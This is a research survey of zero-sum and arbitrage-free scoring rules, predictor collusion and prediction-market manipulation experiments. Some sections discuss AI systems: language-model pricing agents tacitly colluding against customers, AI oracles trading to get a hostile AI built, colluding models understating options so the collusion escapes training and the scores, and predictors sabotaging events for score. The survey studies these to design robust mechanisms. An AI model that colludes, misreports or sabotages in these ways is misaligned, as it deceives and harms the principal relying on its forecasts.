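In a large panel of equally weighted predictors, the coalition's total gain is greatest when it includes half of them. A larger coalition has more disagreement to exploit but fewer outsiders to gain from.

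The members may not know that they belong to a coalition. Chun and Shachter describe a website whose operator collects forecasts from users and promises to pay them as if the forecasts had been passed on. The operator instead submits the same averaged forecast for all of them and keeps the difference. This guarantees the operator a profit whenever the users disagree, even if the operator knows nothing about the subject.

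A coalition that wants to share its gain fairly needs to know what its members really believe. Chun and Shachter report that, under the quadratic score, honesty within the coalition can be an equilibrium if members divide the gain in proportion to their weights and each member expects the group's average belief to match its own.

The principal sees a consensus that doesn't exist. The quadratic score does no harm if the principal uses only the average forecast, because the coalition's average stays the same. But it may do harm under the optimistic rule. For example, replacing forecasts of 0.20 and 0.80 for an action with two forecasts of 0.50 lowers the most favorable forecast, so the principal may choose a different action.

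Arbitrage requires predictors to have different beliefs, and Hudson's proof assumes they all share the same belief. Under that assumption, a coalition that excludes at least one predictor does best by reporting the shared belief for the action taken. Deals about which action the principal takes don't require different beliefs.

### Payment rules without arbitrage

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, presented a scoring rule that stops predictors from guaranteeing themselves a gain through side arrangements. Chun and Shachter had thought such a rule unlikely to exist, and earlier researchers had found one only by excluding forecasts very close to 0 or 1. For two predictors, the rule is the zero-sum score, because the pair's total never changes.

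For m predictors, Neyman and Roughgarden use a quadratic score with doubled penalties, 1 − 2(x − p)², and pay each predictor

own score − (m − 1)² × (score of the others' average forecast) + α × (average probability the others gave to the actual outcome).

The constant α must be either negative or at least 2(m − 1)² times the number of possible outcomes. Only the first term depends on the predictor's own report, so a predictor acting alone does best by reporting honestly.

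The second term makes a coalition's total payment depend only on the average of its members' reports. In the same three-predictor example, suppose the third predictor reports 0.50 and α is close enough to zero to ignore. If the first two report 0.20 and 0.80, their payments total −3.00 whether or not the event happens. The total is the same if both report 0.50, so they no longer gain by hiding their disagreement.

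They can still change their average, but only by risking a lower total. When both report 0.60, their total falls to −3.40 if the event happens and rises to −2.60 if it doesn't. Neyman and Roughgarden proved that any change in a coalition's average lowers its total for at least one outcome. Without the α term, an outsider's extreme forecast could, in rare cases, let the coalition gain under one outcome and lose nothing under the other.

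This rules out guaranteed gains but not expected gains. Suppose all three predictors think an event has a probability of 0.50. If they report honestly, each expects a score of about −1.50. If they all report that the event is certain, each expects a score of about zero. The large second term rewards a predictor when the others are wrong, so all three benefit when they are all wrong.

Neyman (2024) proved in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* that a coalition can always divide such an expected gain so that no member expects to lose and at least one expects to profit. Each member receives what it would have earned by being honest, plus an equal share of the coalition's gain or loss.

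The rule also brings back the incentive to steer that zero-sum scoring removes. With three predictors that honestly report an event's true probability q, each expects

(α − 3) × (1 − 2q(1 − q)).

Each predictor's expected payoff is the same for every action only if α is 3, but the theorem requires α to be negative or at least 16. If α is negative, predictors expect a higher payoff when the principal takes an action whose outcome is hard to predict. In the running example, with α close to zero, each would expect about −1.56 if the principal took A and −1.50 if it took B. If α is at least 16, predictors expect a higher payoff from predictable actions. In both cases, a predictor with no outside stake would care which action the principal took.

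### Drawing opponents at random

*Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (Edwards, 2024) tries to rule out expected gains with two random schemes. In Scoring Pairs, the principal pairs the predictors at random after collecting their forecasts and pays each its raw score minus its partner's. In Scoring Rings, the principal arranges them in a random circle and pays each its raw score minus that of the predictor before it. Predictors don't know in advance who will face whom, which is meant to stop them from coordinating their reports.

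Edwards concludes that neither scheme allows expected arbitrage, but the proofs omit a simple comparison. The principal is equally likely to subtract any rival's score. Averaged over this random draw, each predictor receives its raw score minus the average of the others', which is Hudson's score.

In a ring of three, the earlier pair can still profit by both reporting 0.50. Their combined payment is one member's raw score minus the outsider's, and each member's score is equally likely to be the one used. If they honestly report 0.20 and 0.80, that score is 0.36 or 0.96, which averages 0.66. If both report 0.50, it is always 0.75, so the pair gains 0.09 on average, whether or not the event happens.

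Randomization makes the gain from colluding uncertain. If the draw picks the member who would have scored 0.96, the pair loses 0.21 by colluding. The two schemes therefore prevent a guaranteed profit, as Neyman and Roughgarden's rule does, but they still allow an expected profit.

Edwards also considers predictors that share the same belief. They could all make the same false report and still score zero, but Edwards points out that this is unstable because any one of them could raise its score by reporting truthfully. A large enough stake in the decision, or a binding contract, would remove the incentive to do so.

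### Why these rules do not stop deals about the decision

All these rules concern how much a coalition earns from a given event. A coalition with a stake in the decision can instead change which event the principal observes. If every predictor understates how good action A would be and forecasts action B honestly, the principal takes B and pays them for honest forecasts. A payment rule that uses only the forecasts for the action taken cannot penalize this.

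An honest outsider makes the deal harder, because under the optimistic rule the coalition must then overstate B. But only one member has to do so, and part of its loss goes to the others in the coalition. With n predictors, a coalition of c members loses

0.01 × (n − c)/(n − 1)

in total. In a panel of ten, if the members all have the same stake and share the loss equally, the numbers are as follows.

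| Coalition members | Total loss from the lie | Stake each member needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 2 | 0.0089 | 0.0044 |
| 5 | 0.0056 | 0.0011 |
| 9 | 0.0011 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0 | any positive amount |

A large coalition therefore has an advantage both because its members add their stakes together and because fewer outsiders remain to gain what the coalition loses. One honest outsider makes the lie visible in the record as an inflated forecast for B, but barely deters a coalition of nine from lying.

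### Making a deal hold

These deals need some way to stop members from breaking them. Suppose two predictors agree to report just under 0.50 for A. Either could secretly report 0.60 instead, get A chosen and win about 0.01 from the other.

A contract that shares all scores removes this temptation. A contract can also base payments only on the principal's action, which both predictors can see. If each values B at 0.006, neither gains by lying alone, because the lie loses 0.01. But predictor 2 can promise predictor 1 a payment of 0.005 if the principal takes B. Predictor 1 then has a total stake of 0.011, enough for it to overstate B and accept the loss. Predictor 2 stays honest and wins the 0.01.

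The principal's payments can help predictors check each other's forecasts. With only two predictors, each can use its own score to work out the other's forecast for the action taken. Suppose predictor 1 forecasts 0.50, the outcome is good, and it receives a zero-sum score of −0.09. Its raw score was 0.75, so its rival's was 0.84, which means the rival forecast 0.60. The principal could make this harder by using more predictors or by paying one combined sum after many decisions. But it could not hide that a predictor had broken a pact against action A if everyone saw the principal take A.

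Without contracts, predictors may keep a deal because they will meet again. The folk theorem, a standard result about repeated games, implies that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation by threatening to end it after a betrayal. This threat works only if the predictors have outside stakes that let them gain jointly, because zero-sum scores alone leave them no joint gain to lose.

Suppose two predictors each value B at 0.004 and face the same choice every round. Let δ be the weight they give to the next round's payoff relative to the current one, and let k multiply all the scores. If they keep understating A, each gains 0.004 per round. If one breaks the pact, it gains 0.01k once, and both then report honestly and gain nothing. The pact holds if

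0.004/(1 − δ) ≥ 0.01k.

For the pact to hold, δ must be at least 0.60 at k = 1 and at least 0.996 at k = 100. If δ is 0.95, any k above 8 breaks the pact. Larger scores can therefore prevent a deal that relies on patience, but they have no effect on a contract that shares all scores.

### Experiments with language models

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models cooperate in this way when they set prices. In each simulated market, agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open-source reasoning model, sold competing products. They could not talk to each other and were told to maximize their own profits over time. In most versions, they could see up to 100 rounds of past prices.

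The competitive price for two sellers was about $1.47, and the price that would maximize their joint profit was about $1.92. Two patient agents settled at an average of $1.80 in all ten runs. The researchers then changed one condition at a time, running each variation ten times.

| Sellers | Average price | Above $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one that valued only current profit | $1.62 | 10% |
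| Two agents, one unable to see its rival's prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | $1.78 | 21% |
| Three patient agents | $2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient agents | $1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient agents | $1.51 | 3% |

Two agents that valued only current profit charged the competitive price. The main results also held for GPT-5-mini, a more capable model. Explicitly telling agents to avoid collusion affected their behavior.

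These agents could both gain from cooperating, since high prices benefit both sellers at the customers' expense. They therefore resemble predictors with a shared stake rather than predictors that care only about zero-sum scores. If a principal's predictors share a stake, the experiments suggest that hiding past forecasts and using at least four or five predictors may help, but that adding just one predictor may not.

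Using different models is a less reliable remedy. In the experiments of Keppo and colleagues, the larger model led and the smaller one followed, so prices stayed high. Pairing a language model with a simple trial-and-error learning algorithm did prevent stable collusion. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) also found that mixing different language models does not reliably disrupt collusion.

Other experiments suggest why language models keep prices high. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes a test in which Fish and colleagues inserted worries about a price war into an agent's reasoning and reran the experiment from that point, and prices rose significantly. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), automatically improving the agents' instructions made collusion more stable, and the collusion carried over to markets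 with different demand. A principal that lets predictors refine their own instructions could therefore unintentionally strengthen a tacit deal between them.

### Cooperation without contact

Two copies of the same AI model may not need messages, payments or repeated rounds to coordinate their reports. If a predictor expects its rival to reason exactly as it does, it may choose its report as if it were choosing for both. The two reports are then always identical, so both scores are zero. A predictor with any positive stake in the action would pick whichever report led to its favorite one. With no stake, it would have no reason to prefer an honest report to a false one.

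Whether a predictor reasons this way depends on its decision theory. Under causal decision theory, a predictor considers only what its own report causes, so it treats the rival's report as fixed and would still break the pact to win 0.01. Under other theories, it also considers what its choice implies about the choices of similar reasoners.

An online post about the counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer, describes such a trade between two oracles. Each could use its answer to get readers to build a hostile AI, which would then make the other oracle's hidden forecast come true. An oracle loses nothing by helping when people read its answer, since it gets no reward in that case, and it gets help in return when its answer stays hidden. The oracles don't need to communicate if each can work out how the other reasons. An oracle that follows causal decision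 theory may still join, because if it knows its partner is committed to the trade, it may find that joining raises its own reward. The post proposes an oracle that predicts its partner's behavior by assuming that its own answer will be fixed and harmless, so the partner has nothing to gain by offering the trade.

Two oracles that valued only their zero-sum scores could not both gain from a deal, because raising one's score would lower the other's by the same amount. This protection depends on the principal keeping control of the scores. If the hostile AI could give both oracles the highest possible score, their scores would no longer add up to zero.

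### Would training prevent collusion?

According to the 2023 online post that proposed zero-sum scoring for conditional predictions, the method works only if both AI models learn the intended goal. Models that learned other goals might compromise with each other and pursue something that benefits both. The post describes this as less likely under zero-sum training, because it gives models no reason to influence future situations, and so less reason to develop the long-term planning that a lasting deal would need.

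A commenter replied that if training works well, models cannot collude regularly while training continues. A model that often gave worse forecasts than it could would lose score, and training would correct it. To avoid correction, the model would have to manipulate how training changed it, or never try the behavior that training would reward. The commenter thought collusion could happen only rarely, or in a burst before training eliminated it.

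Hudson's experiments show one setup where this reply is convincing. In one version, Hudson trained a model against a copy of itself and treated the copy's forecasts as fixed. The model therefore got credit for correcting a shared error, even though the copy would soon make the same correction. The simulated principal also gave every action some chance of being chosen, so a small improvement in any forecast could affect the score.

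The reply is weaker if the principal always takes the action that looks best. Suppose two models both report 0.20 for A and 0.50 for B. If training nudges one of them to report 0.21 for A, the principal still takes B and that model's score stays at zero. Only a much larger change would earn a reward, and a training method that works through small adjustments may never reach it.

Rare collusion is also hard to remove by training. If the models understated A in one decision out of 10,000, correcting this would raise either model's average score by only about 0.000001. A principal could still lose a great deal if that decision was important. The principal also couldn't detect the collusion from the scores, because two models that understate A together both score zero, just as two honest models do.

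## Experiments with people who have a stake in the forecast

The formal analysis predicts that people with a stake will distort their forecasts whenever the gain exceeds the penalty. Most experiments testing this use prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 trades at $0.60, the market's estimate of the probability is about 0.60. One trader's profit is another's loss, so anyone who pushes the price away from the event's true probability loses money, on average, to whoever pushes it back. Zero-sum scoring similarly rewards an honest predictor when its rival lies.

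### A bonus on a roll of the dice

Armantier and Treich tested their theory of hedging with forecasters who had no rival and could not influence the event. Participants stated the probabilities of events that depended on the roll of two ten-sided dice, and earned a quadratic score. The experiment had a control condition and six variations. Two variations made the payments larger or purely hypothetical, two gave participants a low or high stake in the event, and two let them bet on it at low or high returns.

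Participants with a stake reported significantly lower probabilities, as the theory predicts for people who use the score as insurance. The more people bet on an event, the more they misreported its probability, which is also evidence of hedging. The effect sizes did not fully match the theory. Biases were larger when the probabilities were harder to work out, which risk aversion alone does not explain.

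Larger payments made the bias worse, while hypothetical payments produced less biased but noisier answers. This matters for zero-sum scoring because multiplying the scores is the main way to outweigh a predictor's stake in the forecast. Larger payments make an honest report riskier for a lone forecaster. They add no risk when the forecaster has an honest rival, because an honest report then earns zero whatever happens. But if the rival's forecast is wrong, the payoff from an honest report depends on the outcome again, so a risk-averse predictor has a reason to move its report toward its rival's.

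### Manipulators who paid for their own trades

In 2006, Hanson, Oprea and Porter published an experiment on a laboratory market for an asset with three possible values. Half of the traders knew that one of the values was wrong, and the other half knew that another was wrong, so together they had enough information to identify the true value. In one version, some traders also earned a bonus that rose with the median price, so they had a reason to push it up. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) write in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* that the manipulation was ineffective because the other traders knew its direction and allowed for it.

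*Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?* (Oprea and Porter, 2008) describes a follow-up in which the manipulators' bonus depended on observers' beliefs instead of the price. The asset was worth either 0 or 100, and each trader saw a private signal that was right two times out of three. Observers watched the trading and earned a fixed sum for guessing the value correctly. The manipulators had a target value, chosen independently of the true one, and earned more when more observers guessed it. The manipulators tried to move prices, but the observers' forecasts were no less accurate.

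In both experiments, the manipulators' bonuses came on top of their trading profits, so any losing trades reduced their earnings. Several manipulators shared a goal, and each would have preferred to let the others take the losses needed to achieve it. Two predictors that share a stake have the same free-rider problem under zero-sum scoring.

Veiga and Vorsatz removed the profit motive by using a robot that bought early and sold late regardless of the price. According to Deck and colleagues, the robot raised average prices when the asset's value was low and some traders knew it, but it had no significant effect on the final price. The robot also made money, while the human traders lost money.

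### Manipulators paid for other people's mistakes

Deck and colleagues designed their experiment to favor the manipulators. Eight traders bought and sold a contract worth 100 if an event called Black occurred and 0 if White occurred. Each trader saw a signal that was right two times out of three. Thirty forecasters watched the market and divided 100 units between the two events. Their payoffs worked like a proper scoring rule.

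Four more participants took turns as the manipulator, who was active in 16 of the 20 rounds. The manipulator knew which event had occurred and held a third of the money in the market. The manipulator's pay depended only on how much the forecasters put on the wrong event, not on trading gains or losses. An average of 50 units earned the manipulator $6.25, and 100 units earned $12.50. The traders and forecasters knew that a manipulator might be active, but not in which rounds.

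For comparison, the researchers ran two sessions without manipulators, each with eight traders and ten forecasters. In one, they gave the traders extra cash to check that any effect did not come simply from more money in the market. The average price in these sessions had correlations of 0.69 and 0.59 with the best possible estimate from all the signals combined. In the session with manipulators, the correlation was 0.02. Forecasters with experience from an earlier session did no better than guessing, and the ten novices did worse, with a correlation of −0.51 between their investments and the truth.

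The manipulators did not need to push the price to the wrong side of 50, because a forecaster who learns nothing from the market will split the money evenly, and that was already worth $6.25 to the manipulator. One manipulator took part in 82% of a round's trades, mostly by accepting other people's offers to buy and sell, and the price stayed flat. The manipulators made trading profits in almost 70% of their rounds, while the ordinary traders lost an average of 9%. The losses that are supposed to discourage manipulation often did not occur, probably because the manipulators knew the truth.

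Offers that nobody had yet accepted still contained information. The manipulators took part in 57% of trades but made only 22% of the offers, and the balance between offers to buy and offers to sell depended on which event had occurred. The most successful forecasters followed this balance and ignored the price. A manipulator who expected this could presumably place misleading offers too.

The researchers ran only one session per condition, and the same eight traders took part in all 20 rounds of a session. The experiment therefore shows that manipulators can make a market useless, but it provides little evidence of how often they would succeed.

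### When decision-makers suspect manipulation

Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, also examined how people use the prices. They ran 14 sessions with eight traders and four managers each, 168 participants in total. In each round, one of three states of the world was true. Half of the traders could rule out one of the false states, and the other half could rule out the other. They traded a separate contract for each state. The managers saw the prices and voted for one of three policies, each suited to a different state, or for the status quo.

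Managers and ordinary traders each earned 400 units if the managers chose the right policy, lost 400 if they chose a wrong one, and earned 100 under the status quo. In randomly chosen rounds, two of the eight traders were manipulators. They earned 1,000 units if the managers chose the policy for the state that the manipulators knew to be false, lost 400 under either of the other two policies, and earned 100 under the status quo.

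The manipulators had much more at stake in the policy decision than they could lose by trading. Their starting cash and contracts were worth 250 units, while replacing the right policy with their favorite was worth 1,400. Even confusing the managers into keeping the status quo was worth 500.

In half of the sessions, the researchers announced before each round whether it included manipulators. In the other half, the managers and ordinary traders knew only that each round had a 50% chance of including them.

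| Round | True state had the highest price | Votes that followed the highest price | Right policy chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No manipulators, announced | 93% | 89% | 93% |
| No manipulators, not announced | 95% | 76% | 76% |
| Manipulators, announced | 75% | 59% | 59% |
| Manipulators, not announced | 68% | 58% | 43% |

Suspicion of manipulation was enough to make the managers' votes considerably worse. When there were no manipulators but the managers could not be sure of that, the highest price was right 95% of the time, yet a quarter of the votes did not follow it. If each manager's vote had been decisive, those votes would have earned an average of 237 units, compared with 374 for always following the highest price. Votes for the status quo increased significantly, while the fall in votes for the right policy narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

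When manipulators took part, the managers' votes were worth less than the 100 units they could have earned by always choosing the status quo. Prices were less reliable in these rounds, but following them would still have paid better. When the highest price was at least four times the second highest, it was right in 25 of 28 markets. Many managers nevertheless voted for a policy that the prices did not favor.

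Announcing the manipulators seemed to help the other traders resist them slightly, but there were only seven sessions of each kind, so some of the difference may be due to chance. Manipulators earned an average of 605 units when the researchers announced them and 667 otherwise. Both averages were more than the 250 units they would have had if they had not traded and the managers had chosen the right policy.

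Choo and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Maciejovsky and Budescu that compared markets with group discussions when some participants had reasons to mislead. The markets were more accurate, but people trusted the groups more.

### Why a manipulator might improve a market

*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) argues that manipulators can make prices more accurate. In its model, a manipulator wants the price to be close to a target that the other traders don't know. These traders adjust for the average target, so it has no effect on prices. The rest of the manipulator's trading is unpredictable, and better-informed traders can profit from it. The prospect of profit leads people to trade more and gather more information.

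In *Rah Price Manipulators*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that prices become more accurate on average when traders know that someone may want to manipulate them. He accepts that any particular purchase raises the price if everyone else's behavior stays the same.

Hanson and Oprea adapted economist Albert Kyle's model of trading. An original calculation with the standard version of that model shows which step produces the result. Suppose that N traders know a contract's value, which follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Other people's orders are random, and their total has standard deviation s. A market maker sees only the sum of all orders and sets the price at the contract's expected value given that sum.

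In equilibrium, each informed trader buys s/(σ√N) contracts for every unit by which the true value exceeds the starting price. On average, the price then closes N/(N + 1) of the gap. Each informed trader's average profit is therefore

s/(σ√N) × σ² × 1/(N + 1) = sσ/((N + 1)√N),

and the variance that remains after trading is σ²/(N + 1).

The remaining variance doesn't depend on s. If the number of informed traders is fixed, extra random trading doesn't change accuracy, because the informed traders increase their own trading by just enough to offset it. Accuracy improves only if the higher profits attract more informed traders. Suppose σ and s are both 1 and it costs 0.22 to become informed. Two informed traders would earn 0.236 each, but three would earn only 0.144 each, so two enter and one third of the original variance remains. If a manipulator doubles s, three would earn 0.289 each and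 four would earn 0.20 each, so three enter and one quarter of the original variance remains.

The argument fails if nobody can become better informed. Both Deck and colleagues and Choo and colleagues fixed the number of traders and their information in their experiments, so manipulation could not bring in new traders or lead existing ones to learn more.

It can also fail if informed traders are too cautious, or have too little cash, to bet enough to fully offset a wealthy manipulator. *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2004), the first version of the paper, assumed that traders were risk-neutral.

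A third assumption is that the manipulator's trades are unrelated to the truth. This did not hold in Deck and colleagues' experiment, where the manipulators knew the answer and wanted to hide it.

Finally, the other traders have to suspect that a manipulator may be present. A commenter on Hanson's post asked how a market could resist manipulators without also ignoring insiders, since the two can look the same. In the model, the market cannot tell them apart, so an individual manipulator can still move the price. If nobody expects manipulation, traders may treat every such move as new information. Hanson concedes that the theory offers no absolute guarantee.

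### Planted trades on a live site

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested price manipulation when traders had no particular reason to suspect it. They used 817 markets on Manifold, a prediction site where most users trade in a play currency that, at the time, they could turn into donations to charity. They randomly chose whether to push each market's price up by 5 percentage points, down by 5 points, or leave it alone, so their trades contained no information about the outcome. They excluded markets that would have cost more than about $2 to move.

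The manipulation initially pushed the two groups of markets 10 points further apart. This effect shrank to 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days.

Prices recovered faster in some markets than in others. In the first week, they moved back 47% of the way if another forecasting site, Metaculus, had the same question, and 23% otherwise. They moved back 33% of the way in markets with many traders and 17% in those with few. The largest difference, and the only one significant at the usual 5% level, was between markets with much trading in the previous 24 hours (51%) and those without (19%). The researchers did not assign these features at random, so the features may not have caused the faster recovery.

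Rasooly and Rozzi's model helps explain why the corrections were incomplete. Its traders are risk-averse and have limited funds, so each bets only a limited amount against a price that looks wrong. In a simulation with 11 traders, the price returned only about 40% of the way. It returned even less if traders took the price as evidence, and not at all if they adopted it as their own belief. A second site may help because it gives traders an estimate that the manipulator has not touched.

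In a follow-up with 110 markets whose currency users could exchange for dollars, the researchers moved prices by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72. The resulting price gap shrank faster than in most of the play-money markets, but it remained on each of the six days with complete data.

Earlier field studies had found that manipulation faded quickly. In a 1998 study by Camerer, large bets on racehorses stopped affecting the odds within about 20 minutes. But Camerer canceled the bets after about 12 minutes, and regular racegoers may have broadly agreed on what the odds should be. Rhode and Strumpf found that prices in political markets soon recovered from almost every historical attack, but Rasooly and Rozzi point out that it is hard to know what those prices would have been without the attack.

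### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how much manipulators could lose compared with what they could gain. Under zero-sum scoring, a predictor gains from lying only if its stake is worth more than the score it loses. In the experiment of Deck and colleagues, trading losses did not affect the manipulator's pay. In the 2006 and 2008 experiments, where manipulation failed, losses came out of the manipulators' earnings. This was also true in the experiment of Choo and colleagues, but the stakes there were far larger than any possible trading loss.

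It also matters whether manipulators can earn their reward just by causing confusion. Traders who get a bonus for high prices have to push prices up, and other traders can allow for this if they know about it. In the 2008 experiment, the manipulators' bonus depended on observers' guesses, but their target was unrelated to the truth. Making the observers guess at random would have helped the manipulators when the target was false and hurt them when it was true, so they would have gained nothing on average. In the two experiments where manipulation succeeded, manipulators could gain from confusion alone. In the experiment by Deck and colleagues, they gained when forecasters learned nothing and split their money evenly. In the one by Choo and colleagues, they gained when the managers fell back on the status quo. In Choo and colleagues' theoretical model, manipulators can hide the true state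 but cannot make a false one look more likely.

The other traders also need a good enough reason to correct the price. A trader whose only information is a signal wrong a third of the time cannot safely bet much against a wealthy manipulator. On Manifold, moving the prices cost so little that correcting them could not have earned anyone much.

Knowing about the manipulation helps traders more reliably than it helps decision-makers. The traders in the 2006 experiment knew the direction of the bias and could discount it, but the managers in Choo and colleagues' study often responded to the threat of manipulation by rejecting accurate prices.

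### What remains untested for zero-sum scores

None of these experiments paid two forecasters the difference between their scores while giving one or both a stake in the decision, so they don't test the thresholds calculated for zero-sum scoring.

Zero-sum scoring should be more robust than a market in one respect. An honest predictor gains from its rival's lie even if it doesn't detect the lie, provided the principal checks the forecast containing it, whereas a trader has to notice that a price is wrong and risk money to correct it.

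But the experiments never tested what happens when a lie goes unchecked. The dice landed and the contracts paid out regardless of what anyone decided. In the experiment by Choo and colleagues, for instance, participants learned the true state even if the managers chose the wrong policy. Two predictors that share a stake can avoid such a check if both understate the better action, so that it isn't chosen and its outcome is never observed.

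Hudson's proof assumes that the principal always follows its decision rule, but the managers' distrust suggests that a real principal might not. A principal that distrusts the most favorable forecast might average the forecasts instead, but then a biased predictor can get the decision it prefers without losing any score.

A fairly simple experiment could test this directly. Two participants would learn that action A has a 0.60 chance of success and action B a 0.50 chance, and each would receive $100 times the difference between their quadratic scores. One would also receive a bonus if the principal took B. By the earlier calculation, that participant, if risk-neutral, should start to overstate B's chance of success when the bonus exceeds $1. However, someone who reports just over 0.60 for B instead of the honest 0.50 would gain about $9 if B succeeds and lose about $11 if it fails. People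 may not notice an average loss of $1 among swings of that size, so they might lie for smaller bonuses than the theory predicts. Risk aversion would have the opposite effect. If both participants received the bonus, the experiment could also test whether they learn to understate A together without communicating.

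## Betting markets in which a trader can affect the event

Unlike the participants in those experiments, forecasters outside the laboratory can often change the events they forecast. For example, employees who forecast when a product will ship may also be building it. Such forecasters can have a reason to interfere even without an outside stake in the event, because one outcome can earn them a better score than another.

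### How a score can reward sabotage

The calculations in this section are original. Two predictors both believe that Bob has a 0.90 chance of winning an election, and the principal uses the quadratic score. If both report honestly, each expects a raw score of 1 − 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.91. If predictor 1 instead secretly gets Bob to withdraw and reports 0, its forecast is certain to be right, so its raw score is 1, a gain of 0.09.

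Predictor 2 has no information about this, so it still reports 0.90 and scores 1 − 0.90² = 0.19. Under zero-sum scoring, predictor 1 receives 1 − 0.19 = 0.81, compared with zero if both had reported honestly and Bob had stayed in the race. The reward for getting rid of Bob is nine times as large as under the raw score, because predictor 1 now also gains from predictor 2's error.

Zero-sum scoring also changes which outcome predictor 1 prefers. Under the raw score, guaranteeing Bob's victory would pay as much as forcing him out, since either would make the result certain. Under the zero-sum score, guaranteeing his victory earns only (1 − 0.90)² = 0.01. More generally, a predictor that secretly moves the probability from q to q′ and reports q′, while its rival still reports q, expects a score of

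(q′ − q)².

Minor interference therefore earns very little. Lowering Bob's chance from 0.90 to 0.80 is worth 0.01, and the large rewards come from complete upsets.

Predictor 1's scoring advantage depends on secrecy. If predictor 2 heard about the withdrawal in time, it would also report 0, and both would score zero. A rival that only suspects interference does worse. If predictor 1 could decide the election either way without giving anything up, predictor 2's safest report would be 0.50. Predictor 2 would then lose 0.25 whatever the outcome, and its report would give the principal no information.

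Multiplying the scores by k helps deter lying, but it also multiplies the reward for sabotage by k. At k = 100, Bob's withdrawal is worth 81.

The optimistic rule doesn't help either. In the running example, action A has a 0.60 chance of a good outcome and B has 0.50. Suppose predictor 1 can secretly make A fail. It reports 0 for A, and its rival reports 0.60. The principal goes by the more favorable forecast, so it ignores predictor 1's accurate warning and takes A. A fails, and predictor 1 wins 0.60² = 0.36. Under the mean rule, A's average would drop to 0.30, but predictor 1 could keep A ahead by also reporting 0 for B, which would lower B's average to 0.25.

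In the online discussion of Hudson's 2024 post, a reader suggested that if everyone else expected Bob to win, a predictor could bet on his opponent and bribe Bob to drop out. Hudson agreed that predictors able to influence the world would have this incentive, but replied that by default a predictive model can only make predictions.

The case doesn't contradict Hudson's proof, because a change in how predictable the world is cancels out only if every predictor knows about it, and nobody told Bob's other forecasters. Whether Hudson's reply holds depends on who the predictors are. It holds for a model whose only output is a forecast, provided nobody else acts on its behalf, but not for people, companies, or an AI system that can also send messages and spend money.

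### Payments that never reward harm

In 2003, news broke of a US defense research project that would have used prediction markets to guide policy, with terrorist attacks as a possible topic. The government quickly dropped the plan after a political uproar in which critics objected that someone might profit from an attack. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction Mechanisms That Do Not Incentivize Undesirable Actions*, asked whether any payment rule could avoid this problem. They call an action undesirable if it lowers the principal's expected utility, and a payment rule principal-aligned if it never rewards such an action.

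In one of their examples, a software company asks an employee whether a product will be released on time. An employee who puts the chance at 0.40 expects a quadratic score of 0.76, but could get 1 by making sure the product is late.

Shi and colleagues proved that a proper scoring rule is principal-aligned only if an honest predictor's expected payment has the form

g(the principal's expected utility),

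where g never decreases and is convex, meaning that its slope never falls.

With two outcomes, this is easy to arrange. Say the company pays the quadratic score but deducts 1 if the product is late. The deduction doesn't depend on the report, so honesty is still the best policy, and an honest employee now expects

1 − q(1 − q) − (1 − q) = q².

At q = 0.40 that is 0.16. Sabotage would reduce it to zero, and working late to guarantee the release would raise it to 1.

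With three or more outcomes, the principal loses some information because its payments can depend only on the expected utility that a report implies. If the possible outcomes are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to the company, a forecast that the middle one is certain earns the same as a forecast of even odds between the best and the worst, so an employee has no financial reason to tell the company which of these situations it faces. The restriction is weaker if the principal only needs to rule out certain harmful acts. Shi and colleagues show that if all of those acts shift the probabilities in broadly the same direction, the principal can align any proper score with bounded payments by adding a fixed bonus to each outcome.

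A betting operator wants nobody to make the event more or less likely, so it can't use this remedy. To remove both incentives, the expected payment would have to be the same whatever the event's probability, which is possible only if the payment doesn't depend on accuracy.

Even for a principal that knows what it wants, protection gets expensive as the number of predictors grows. In a market where each predictor pays off the one before, the principal's total cost doesn't depend on how many take part, because most of the payments cancel out. Shi and colleagues proved that aligned payments can't cancel in this way if no honest predictor expects to lose by taking part and each has at least c to gain from thinking about the question. Shi, Conitzer and Guo's *Erratum to* the paper (2009) defines the second condition to mean that, for any fixed dummy report, honesty would pay at least c more under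 some true distribution.

Under these conditions, an aligned rule requires the principal to pay each predictor at least c when the principal's best outcome is almost certain. With n predictors, the principal may therefore owe cn at once, compared with c for the market. Subtracting one predictor's score from another's would reduce the total payment, but it would also bring back the reward for proving a rival wrong.

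An original calculation gives the bonus needed for the same protection under zero-sum scoring. Suppose the principal wants Bob to win and adds a bonus of w to each predictor's score if he does. If the rival accurately forecasts Bob's chance as q and a predictor then secretly lowers it to q′, the predictor gains (q − q′)² from its rival but loses w(q − q′) in expected bonus. A bonus of w = 1 is therefore always enough. With that bonus, a predictor that got Bob to withdraw would gain 0.81 and lose 0.90. The bonus gives each predictor a harmless stake in the good outcome, but the principal has to specify which outcome is good and pay every predictor 1 whenever it occurs. If the principal multiplies the scores by k, it must multiply the bonus by k too.

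Shi and colleagues conclude that it may be impractical to let people join such a scheme freely, because some would join just to collect the subsidy. They think it could work inside an organization, where the number of forecasters is naturally limited. Their model leaves out the effort or expense of acting, so it shows only that the payments won't make anyone's behavior worse than it would have been without them. An employee who already had a reason to delay the product might still do so.

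### Traders who also vote on the result

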